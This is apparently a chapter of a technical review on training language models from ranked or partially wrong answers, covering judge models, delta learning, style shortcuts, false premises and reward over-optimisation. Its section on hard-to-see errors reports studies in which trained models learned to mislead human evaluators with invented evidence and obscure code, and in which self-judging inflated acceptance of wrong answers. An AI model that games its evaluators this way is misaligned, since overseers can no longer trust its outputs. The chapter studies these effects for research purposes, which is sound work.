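A much larger system has also used graded errors. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Such a proof has no final number to compare with a reference answer, and a program cannot check it unless someone first translates it into a formal language, so DeepSeek trained a language model as a judge. The judge gives a proof 1 point if it is complete and rigorous, half a point if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or missing details, and no points if it contains a fatal flaw.

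The judge grades without a reference solution, and its grade forms part of the reward for the model that writes the proofs. If none of that model's attempts at a problem is complete, half marks still distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Using a lot of computation per problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

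DeepSeek first trained the judge to reproduce mathematicians' grades on an initial collection of proofs. Experts also assessed the judge's written criticisms, because a judge can give a bad proof the right grade while describing faults that aren't there. DeepSeek used these assessments to train a second check on whether the faults were real. Later, DeepSeek graded new proofs by collecting many independent judgments and checking the criticisms in them. This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training.

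DeepSeekMath-V2 is good evidence that a model can learn from partial credit when nobody supplies a solution. But the competition results don't show how much the half marks contributed, because they were only one part of the system. The grading also began with people who could tell a sound proof from a flawed one, and the results don't show whether the judge would remain accurate on proofs that no mathematician could grade.

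## Learning from the gap between a weak model and a weaker one

A developer can rank answers without reading them by marking each answer from a better model as chosen and each answer from a worse model as rejected. Some of these labels will be wrong, but they take almost no effort to produce. Experiments with this method provide some of the best evidence that a student model can surpass the answers it learned from, but they also include failures that nobody can yet predict.

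### Ranked demonstrations in robotics

The idea has a forerunner in robotics, where a robot that imitates a clumsy demonstration learns to be clumsy. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, ranked poor demonstrations from worst to best and trained a reward model on the order. The model gives every moment $s$ of a demonstration a score $r(s)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the totals:

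$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{s \in \tau_j} r(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_i} r(s)\Big)$$

Here $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ are two demonstrations. Suppose a simulated runner covers 2, 4 and 6 metres in three demonstrations. A reward for forward speed fits that order, and reinforcement learning on this reward might produce a run of 12 metres. On simulated robots and Atari games, the trained systems often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

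The same order can also fit other rewards. If the runner also leans further forward in the better demonstrations, a reward for leaning fits equally well, and maximising it makes the runner fall over. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards that predicted new comparisons very accurately but led to poor behaviour when a robot maximised them. Irrelevant features and mistakes in the comparisons made the problem worse.

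### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues proposed a similar idea for language models. Their delta learning hypothesis is that some natural pairs of answers can improve a student beyond the quality of the chosen answer, even if that answer is no better than what the student can already write.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so one success is enough to establish it, even if other pairs fail. A developer still needs to know which pairs work.

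The first controlled test defined quality as the number of bold headings in an answer. Before training, the student, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Bold headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
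| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

A student that had seen no more than three headings in any training answer learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The ranking showed it that more headings were better but not when to stop, since an answer with three headings ranks above one with two whether the ideal number is 4 or 400. This is useful if more is always better, but if quality peaks somewhere, the student can overshoot.

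The last two rows show the kind of control that Yao and colleagues' experiments lacked. Reversing the order reduced the number of headings, while removing the difference between the answers barely changed it.

A second test looked at general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its smaller relative Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. The researchers then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, and its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 63.2 when they reversed the pairs instead, and to 62.7 when they trained the model to imitate its own answers.

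The student had written all the chosen answers itself, so it cannot have improved by copying something better. Reversing the pairs changed the score by 1.1 points, but the gain over the untrained model was only 0.4 points. The student got worse when trained on reversed pairs, whereas in Lee and colleagues' four-combination experiment a student improved even when it learned to prefer wrong answers to right ones.

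### An 8B student and its smaller teachers

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Its developers' preference data used answers from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced all the answers with those of two small models, and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

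| Source of the pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data with strong supervision | – | 63.0 |

All three pairs helped, and the best one matched the original data. However, not all of that gain goes beyond the chosen answers. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the student rose from 31.2% to 42.6%, but Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1%, so the student could have made that gain by learning from a model that was better at mathematics. About a third of the 6.2-point average gain also came from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare chat answers.

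The Llama pair provides cleaner evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 3B model scored 75.7%. The student scored 76.0% before this training and 81.5% after it, which was better than both of its teachers. But the student had earlier learned from answers by people and GPT-4o, so the training may have drawn out skills it already had.

To find out how large the gap should be, the researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The student's gains grew until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the preferred answer in each pair also hardly helped beyond a certain level. Preference training on answers from the 3B model produced a larger gain than imitating answers from the 72B model.

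Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. In both cases, the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones became less likely during training, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when even the rejected answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour.

A model that is stronger on average can still be weaker in one quality. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B model, with resistance scores of 57.6 and 71.1. When the student learned to prefer the 3B model's answers, its resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The reversed gap cannot fully explain this drop, because the student's resistance also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pair, in which the preferred model was the more resistant one (80.5 against 74.4). Geng and colleagues attribute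 part of the decline to the prompts, since the original data also lowered resistance, to 79.1.

### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler student, which sorts points into two classes by logistic regression. Each point $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. A hidden vector $\theta^*$ fixes the correct label, which is 1 if $\theta^* \cdot x$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The student $\theta_0$, the better teacher $\theta_c$ and the worse teacher $\theta_r$ are vectors too, and they label points in the same way. We can give all of them length 1. Accuracy then depends only on the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between a vector and the truth:

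$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers the log-probability of the worse teacher's label. If the teachers agree on a point, the two effects cancel. On average, the points where they disagree move the student in a fixed direction, $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$.

To see whether this helps, split each vector into a part along the truth and an error part $e$ at right angles to it:

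$$\theta_0 = \alpha_0\theta^* + e_0, \qquad v = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r)$$

The student's cosine with the truth is $(\theta_0 + \lambda v)\cdot\theta^*$ divided by the length of $\theta_0 + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the distance moved. Its rate of change at the start is

$$\begin{aligned}
\kappa &= v\cdot\theta^* - \alpha_0\,(v\cdot\theta_0) \\
&= (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e_0\cdot(e_c - e_r)
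\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches the truth. The second term measures how much the difference between the teachers adds to the student's own errors. Training helps at first if the first term is larger than the second.

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%. Their cosines are 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309, so the useful signal is 0.279 × (1 − 0.654), or about 0.096. The total depends on how the errors align.

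| Teachers' errors | Total κ |
|---|---|
| Both at right angles to the student's | 0.096 |
| Better teacher's in the same direction as the student's, worse teacher's at right angles | −0.29 |
| Worse teacher's in the same direction as the student's, better teacher's at right angles | 0.55 |
| Both in the same direction as the student's | 0.16 |

The ranking is right on average in every row, but in the second row training makes the student worse. The student's error part has length 0.588 and the better teacher's has length 0.809, so the second term is 0.809 × 0.588 × 0.809 = 0.385, four times the useful signal. A cosine of just over 0.25 between those two error directions would be enough to make training harmful at first.

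In the last row, the subtraction cancels most of the error that the two teachers share. An error that only the better teacher makes is therefore more dangerous than one that both make, which is a reason to take both teachers from one model family.

The proof that training usually works relies on the fact that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, which makes the first row typical. For teachers and students with these accuracies, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of random teacher pairs improve the student in more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models have far more parameters than that, but their errors are not random directions. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them.

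The improvement that the theorem guarantees from one pair is also very small. In the first row of the table, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continued indefinitely, the student would point along $v$ and its accuracy would fall to about 57%, below that of both teachers. As with the headings, the data provide the right direction but don't indicate when to stop.

The student would do much better with many independent pairs. If it learned equally from a hundred pairs of such teachers with unrelated errors, most of the errors would average out while the useful part of $v$ remained, and the student could reach about 88%. Averaging would help less if the pairs shared errors.

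### Wider gaps and checked labels

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee and colleagues tested the method on models trained for step-by-step reasoning. They paired solutions to mathematics problems, preferring a 7B model's solution to a 3B model's without checking either answer. Training on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B about as much as training on pairs of right and wrong solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse.

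They then kept the 3B model's solutions as the rejected ones and took the chosen ones from increasingly strong models, up to 49B. The student's scores on mathematics hardly changed, perhaps because it was already good at the subject, but its scores on science and programming rose steadily. An AI judge rated how well each step followed from the last, and the gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a five-point scale. However, the chosen solutions also improved in absolute terms, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a wider gap from that of better solutions. The strongest models that wrote the chosen solutions were also better than the student.

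Labelling by model size treats the larger model's answer as the better one, which it may not always be. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based ones on 80.5% of pairs, and that training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average, 62.9 against 63.4. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked the labels against known answers for seven pairs of models, three solving mathematics problems and four answering questions with a search tool.

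Exactly one of the two answers was correct in only 17.6% to 23.6% of cases. In those cases, the larger model had the correct answer 84.5% to 89.1% of the time in search, but only 66.3% to 66.8% of the time in mathematics. About a third of the mathematics labels that could be checked were therefore wrong.

The remaining cases matter most for learning from wrong answers, and Sun and colleagues say both answers in them are usually wrong. That is plausible for the search questions, where the models score poorly. It does not fit the mathematics problems, which came from GSM8K, a benchmark on which Qwen3-4B scores 78.5%. If the model does about as well on the training questions, both answers can be wrong in at most about a fifth of its pairs. Wrong-over-wrong pairs therefore probably make up most of the search experiments but not most of the mathematics experiments.

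All seven pairs raised the average score of the main student, Qwen3-8B, which was better than any of the models that wrote the answers. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.7 points in reasoning and from 0.2 to 3.0 in search. But the researchers left out pairs that had failed, so these results overstate the method's reliability. A pair from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained with a simulated search engine, lowered the student's score on one benchmark by 1.3 points, and a pair from another self-training method failed similarly. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models had trained in simulations of different difficulty and so differed in more than ability, but they have no way to predict which pairs will help.

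Training on the data from several pairs at once gave a lower average than training on the best single pair. Training on each pair separately and then merging the changes to the student's weights worked better. It raised the reasoning average from 72.5 to 79.3, compared with 77.2 for the best single pair. This fits the idea that the useful parts of different gaps add up while their errors partly cancel.

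The Allen Institute for AI also used the method in a larger project, to build preference data for Olmo 3, its family of open models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 team found that pairs labelled by model size and pairs labelled by an AI judge complement each other, with neither strictly better.

### How a fixed pair of models teaches style

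Curci and colleagues themselves got much worse results. They started with preference data in which many models had written the answers and an AI judge had ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original judged data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT, the student model it was designed for, by 4.80 points across four benchmarks. Training on answers from each of five larger-smaller pairs changed that score by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with a mean of −0.14.

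This student did worst of the five tested on all five pairs. The other four, tested on seven benchmarks, gained between 0.14 and 0.82 points on average. Each of them gained more from the judged data, between 0.52 and 3.83 points. The largest single loss was 2.99 points, for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which the researchers trained on only one pair.

Curci and colleagues attribute the difference to style. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bold type, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the smaller model uses it in a share $p_r$. Somebody who must guess which answer is the chosen one, and can see only the bold type, picks the answer that has it and tosses a coin if both or neither do. If the models write independently, the guess is right with probability

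$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Acc} &= p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] \\
&= \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r)
\end{aligned}$$

If the weak model uses bold type in 90% of its answers and the weaker model in 30%, picking the answer with bold type, and guessing when both or neither have it, identifies the chosen answer 80% of the time. The student can therefore lower its loss by learning to use bold type, even if this doesn't improve its answers. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't fix this, because they still differ in how often they use bold type.

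Averaging across subjects can also mask the shortcut. If the larger model uses more bold type than the smaller one in mathematics but less in programming, the average difference may be zero. A student can still exploit the difference within each subject, because it can tell a mathematics question from a programming question.

The data contained such shortcuts. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was longer about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged data. For mathematics answers, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bullet points and how an answer marks its final result. It scored a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models, whose answers differed little in length, and 100% of the time for another pair.

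During training, students learned to put single-pair data in the labelled order about 27 percentage points more often than judged data, yet their benchmark scores improved less with single-pair data. We would expect this if they were learning style. But Curci and colleagues did not retrain with the style differences removed, which they considered impractical for such varied data, so the results do not prove that style caused the poor scores.

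If the problem is the habits of two particular models, using more models should reduce it. A model that uses a lot of bold type would then write the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others. Curci and colleagues tested this with nine models in three tiers of ability, always treating the answer from the higher tier as the chosen one.

| Student | Average single pair | Nine models | Judged data |
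|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more models helped three of the four students but closed less than half of the gap to the judged data. Much of the gain was in following explicit instructions, while some scores in mathematics and programming fell. Using more models also cannot remove a tendency that the stronger ones share. For example, if better models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

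### Why the results differ

The closest comparison is between two OLMo 2 students without prior preference training. Geng and colleagues trained a 7B version on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, which raised its average by 5.0 points. Curci and colleagues trained the 1B version on their five pairs and saw almost no change. The judged data raised each student's average by 4.8 points, so both students could learn from preferences.

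The choice of benchmarks does not explain the difference, because Geng and colleagues' student improved on versions of all four benchmarks that Curci and colleagues used, including a gain of 7.1 points on GSM8K. Style shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation either, because the formula applies to any fixed pair of models, including the pairs that worked, though the shortcuts may be stronger in some pairs than in others. In the Qwen 2.5 data, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the student could not have improved just by learning to write more. But Curci and colleagues' 1B student got its worst result from OLMo 2 7B over 1B, the pair with almost no difference in length.

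That pair may have failed because its rejected answers were too good. They came from the finished OLMo 2 1B model, which scores 67.5% on GSM8K, while the student scored 51.9%. Training pushed the student away from answers often better than its own, much as in the two Qwen pairings that failed for Geng and colleagues. This explanation doesn't fit every case either, since Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 53.4%, gained most from a pair with the same rejected answers.

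Some of the results disagree less than they seem to. Students that have already been through preference training may have less to gain from more of it. Geng and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 0.4 points from training to prefer its answers to a smaller model's, within the range of results for Curci and colleagues' four other students. But Sun and colleagues' Qwen3-8B was also a finished model, and it gained up to 4.7 points.

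The two OLMo 2 experiments still differ in student size, teachers and training settings. Training the 1B student on Geng and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 pair, and the 7B student on Curci and colleagues' pairs, would show which of these differences matters. Until somebody does this, a developer has to try a pair and test the result.

### Does the method need reference answers after all?

Researchers can prefer the larger model's attempt at a training question without knowing the answer, but they have to know that the larger model is better. They usually learn this from benchmarks with answer keys. Sun and colleagues used benchmark scores to confirm that each larger model beat its smaller relative. Curci and colleagues could not use size to compare models from different families, so they sorted their nine models by scores in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Researchers also used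 answer keys to find which pairs had failed.

The method therefore needs far fewer reference answers than ordinary training, but it still needs some. To use it on questions that nobody can answer, a developer must assume that the model that does better on answerable questions is also less wrong on the others. That may often be true, but in Geng and colleagues' data the larger Qwen model was better on average and worse at resisting harmful requests. If more capable models are prone to a sophisticated error on some question, preferring the larger model's answer would teach the student that error. If a question is so hard that both models are guessing, the labels contain information about style but none about the truth.

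Developers can avoid this assumption by making an answer worse on purpose. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, added random noise to the actions of an imitating robot and ranked its attempts by how little noise they contained. Geng and colleagues suggest creating pairs by deliberately corrupting existing text. A developer could delete a step from a proof or swap two figures in a report, and would know which version was worse without knowing whether the original was right. The student would then learn to avoid that kind of damage, which may have little in common with its own mistakes.

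## When the ranking itself misleads

A ranking can order most pairs correctly and still mislead the student. Sometimes the supervisor cannot see the worst error, and sometimes both answers contain it, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Even an accurate ranking can fail once the student writes answers unlike those the supervisor ranked.

### Errors that are hard to see

A supervisor can penalise only the errors they notice. Suppose one report contains a wrong sum, which the supervisor would notice 90% of the time, and another cites an invented experiment, which they would notice 5% of the time. If the wrong sum has a severity of 2 and the invented experiment has a severity of 10, their average penalties are 1.8 and 0.5. The supervisor will usually rank the report with the invented experiment as less wrong, so the student learns to make errors that the supervisor misses.

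In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgment. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people thought to try.

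These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and its rewards easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

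In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems with its reasoning mode switched off, which kept its accuracy low. The model then judged its own answers without a solution to check them against, and Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

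Most of the training pairs probably ranked one wrong answer above another. Zhou's figures imply that, on the test questions, about 72% of the answers the model accepted before training were wrong, and almost all of those it rejected were wrong too. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from the judge's preferences, not the training method. Other judges also accepted many of the wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of them before training and 57% after, and a panel that required judges from three model families to agree still accepted 55%.

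Zhou largely fixed the problem by making the judge write its own answer before using the student's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. In a programming test, a smaller judge that mostly wrote wrong solutions overrated programs slightly more when it followed the same rule. The rule also cannot rank two wrong answers, because a judge that has the correct solution rejects both. If the supervisor ranks them by their distance from its own answer, training again pulls the student towards the supervisor's guess.

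A critic can help if it finds errors that the judge misses. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model criticise answers to programming and logic problems before a weaker model judged them. They compared this with giving the judge only a defence of the answer. In three of five pairings, the critic lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and made no difference. The judges in those pairings also checked less themselves when they could read the critic's assessment.

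Changing the judge's instructions is less dependable. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text. Telling them to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, but the effect varied by judge. One judge's rejection rate rose by 22.7 percentage points, while another's fell by 1.0.

### Errors that both answers contain

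Suppose a judge scores an answer $y$ by its quality in other respects, $q(y)$, minus a penalty $c$ if it contains a particular error:

$$r(y) = q(y) - c\,e(y)$$

Here $e(y)$ is 1 if the answer contains the error and 0 otherwise. If both the chosen and the rejected answer contain it, the difference between their scores is

$$r(y_c) - r(y_r) = \big(q(y_c) - c\big) - \big(q(y_r) - c\big) = q(y_c) - q(y_r)$$

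When both answers in a pair contain the same error, its penalty $c$ cancels, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choice whether the error is trivial or fatal. A reward model cannot learn $c$ from such pairs, however many the supervisor ranks. It needs some pairs in which only one answer contains the error.

For example, suppose a patient with flu asks which antibiotic to take. Antibiotics don't work against flu viruses, but every answer in the training pairs recommends one. The supervisor prefers an answer that gives a standard dose and lists the side effects to one that is vague about both. The student then learns to recommend antibiotics for flu in more detail.

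Training can also make the right answer less likely. Suppose the student gives a detailed prescription 60% of the time, gives a vague one 30% of the time, and in the remaining 10% correctly explains that antibiotics won't help. If training adds 0.2 to the score of every detailed prescription and changes nothing else, the share of right answers falls from 10% to 8.8%.

If every possible answer deserves the same penalty, that penalty can cancel out of the ranking without harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about any constant error in the scores. It doesn't apply to the antibiotic example, because the student could write an answer without the error.

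Models often accept false premises. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites medical tests in which models complied with illogical requests up to 100% of the time. It also cites an analysis in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. An answer that corrects the patient might therefore lose the comparison even if a developer added it to the pairs.

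A developer who treats the most common answer as the least wrong has a similar problem. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a question attempted 32 times, where 18 attempts share one wrong answer and 10 are right. A majority vote rewards the 18, and training then makes that mistake more common. Shen and colleagues trained a second model on questions with known answers to recognise popular mistakes, then used it to correct the rewards on other questions. Across 92,160 attempts, this cut the number of rewarded wrong answers by 73%. But the second model checks only the two most common answers to each question, so it cannot recover a right answer that the student never writes.

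Developers can look for shared errors by asking the generator for answers that reject each assumption in the question, or by having the supervisor check the assumptions before ranking the answers. Either way, somebody has to recognise that an assumption might be false. On a question beyond current knowledge, every available supervisor may accept the false assumption.

### An order that leads to a dead end

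The best wrong answer by some measure can be a poor starting point for finding the right one. Suppose the task is to pack the most valuable load into a box that holds 10 kg. A lamp weighs 6 kg and is worth £9, a radio weighs 4 kg and is worth £3, and each of two drills weighs 5 kg and is worth £7. The best load is the two drills, worth £14.

A search that adds or swaps one item at a time, always taking the largest gain, first packs the lamp, worth £9, and then adds the radio, bringing the total to £12. It can't improve from there, because swapping the lamp for a drill lowers the total to £10, and swapping the radio for a drill makes the box too heavy.

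| Wrong answer | Value | Changes needed to reach the two drills |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp and radio | £12 | Two swaps, the first of which loses £2 |
| Drill and radio | £10 | One swap |
| One drill | £7 | One addition |

A supervisor who ranks by value puts the lamp and radio first, although that load needs the most rebuilding. Training on this ranking could also push the student away from the best load. If the student's score for a load depends on the number of drills in it, learning to prefer the lamp and radio to the drill and radio lowers the score of loads with drills. The best load contains two drills, so its score falls twice as far as that of the drill and radio.

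Exploration helps if the search has to accept only a few losses before it finds something better. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, accepts a change that loses an amount $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$, so a higher $T$ makes it accept losses more often. With $T = 2$, it accepts the swap that loses £2 about 37% of the time, and it can then replace the radio with the second drill. But it would accept five such losses in a row less than 1% of the time. Developers can encourage a student to explore by continuing to sample varied answers rather than letting it settle on the lamp.

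Ranking by the number of repairs needed would put the drill and radio ahead of the lamp and radio. A supervisor who doesn't know the best load can estimate that number by trying some changes. One swap turns the drill and radio into a load worth £14, while no single change improves the lamp and radio. Ranking the loads by the best result within one change therefore gives the right order. This is practical when repairs are easy to try and their results are easy to measure. For a medical diagnosis, the supervisor would also have to judge every repaired version, and could misjudge any of them.

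### When the scales disagree

If a supervisor ranks answers by several criteria, those criteria may conflict. Suppose a bridge can carry 50 tonnes. One model guesses 52 tonnes, another uses a sound method but miscopies a figure and gets 60, and a third uses a crude rule of thumb and gets 30.

| Criterion | Least wrong | Middle | Most wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 50 | 52 | 60 | 30 |
| Soundness of the method | 60 | 30 | 52 |
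| Safety if somebody relies on the answer | 30 | 52 | 60 |

On two of the three criteria, 52 ranks above 60; on two, 60 ranks above 30; and on two, 30 ranks above 52. A supervisor who follows the majority of criteria therefore ranks the answers in a circle, even though each criterion alone gives a consistent order.

A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, where 30 beats 52, 52 beats 60, and 60 beats 30. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model learns no preference among them. Each answer always beats one of the others, which pushes its score up, and always loses to the other, which pushes it down by the same amount.

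If the data contain three times as many comparisons of 52 with 60 as of either of the other pairs, the best fit gives 52 a score of 1.28, 30 a score of 0.64 and 60 a score of 0. The reward model then ranks 52 above 30 and 30 above 60, which reverses two of the three majority preferences. This order depends on which pair the supervisor happened to compare most often.

Developers can check for circles, where the judge ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, by having it compare every pair in groups of three answers. A judge that picked at random would produce a circle in 25% of groups, so a rate near 25% suggests that the judge is guessing. If the same circles return when the judge repeats the comparisons, they are more likely to come from conflicting criteria than from guessing.

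Scoring each answer on every criterion and adding the scores with fixed weights removes circles, because each answer then has one total. But which answer wins depends on the weights, which somebody has to choose. A developer could avoid that choice by keeping only the pairs in which one answer is better on every criterion, but in the bridge example that would leave no pairs.

### Rankings that fail on the answers training produces

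A reward model can rank every answer in a sample correctly and still fail on the answers that training later produces. If it has learned to prefer shorter routes, for example, it may give its highest score to a route that uses a nonexistent road. Training the student to score higher also makes it more likely to find such answers. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation.

Accuracy can drop on new data even before anyone optimises the score. Le and colleagues tried to improve transfer by penalising internal changes in the model. One reward model trained with this penalty was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than its weak supervisor on the original dataset but 2.6 points less accurate on another.

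Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation with a large reward model standing in for people. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons and then guided the student. The student's true score, as judged by the large model, rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

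Here $d$ is the square root of the student's KL divergence from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve's slope, $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, reaches zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Beyond that point, more training makes the student worse, although the smaller reward model's score can keep rising. More comparisons generally led to better true scores. Penalizing the student for drifting from its starting point had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model.

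Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern when a language model graded answers against lists of criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini's grades as the reward, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite directions.

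Yang and colleagues then removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so the student could not rely on satisfying any particular one. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50% to about 57%. The score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much a student can gain from a given number of comparisons. They assume that the true scores of different answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the student's average gain $\Delta$ satisfies

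$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question. The limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

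The theorem assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Training on ranked errors needs comparisons to give such information, so that comparing routes of 8 and 11 can teach a student to prefer a route of 5. The same study's experiments are more relevant, because their reward models had to score answers to new questions. The best achievable gain still grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$. These experiments selected among answers that a fixed model had already written, so they don't show how much a student could improve if training changed what it writes.

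Limiting the divergence does not always prevent harm. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% on 84 test questions between steps 15 and 45 of 476, although its KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, it had lost 43 percentage points on a larger test, while its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

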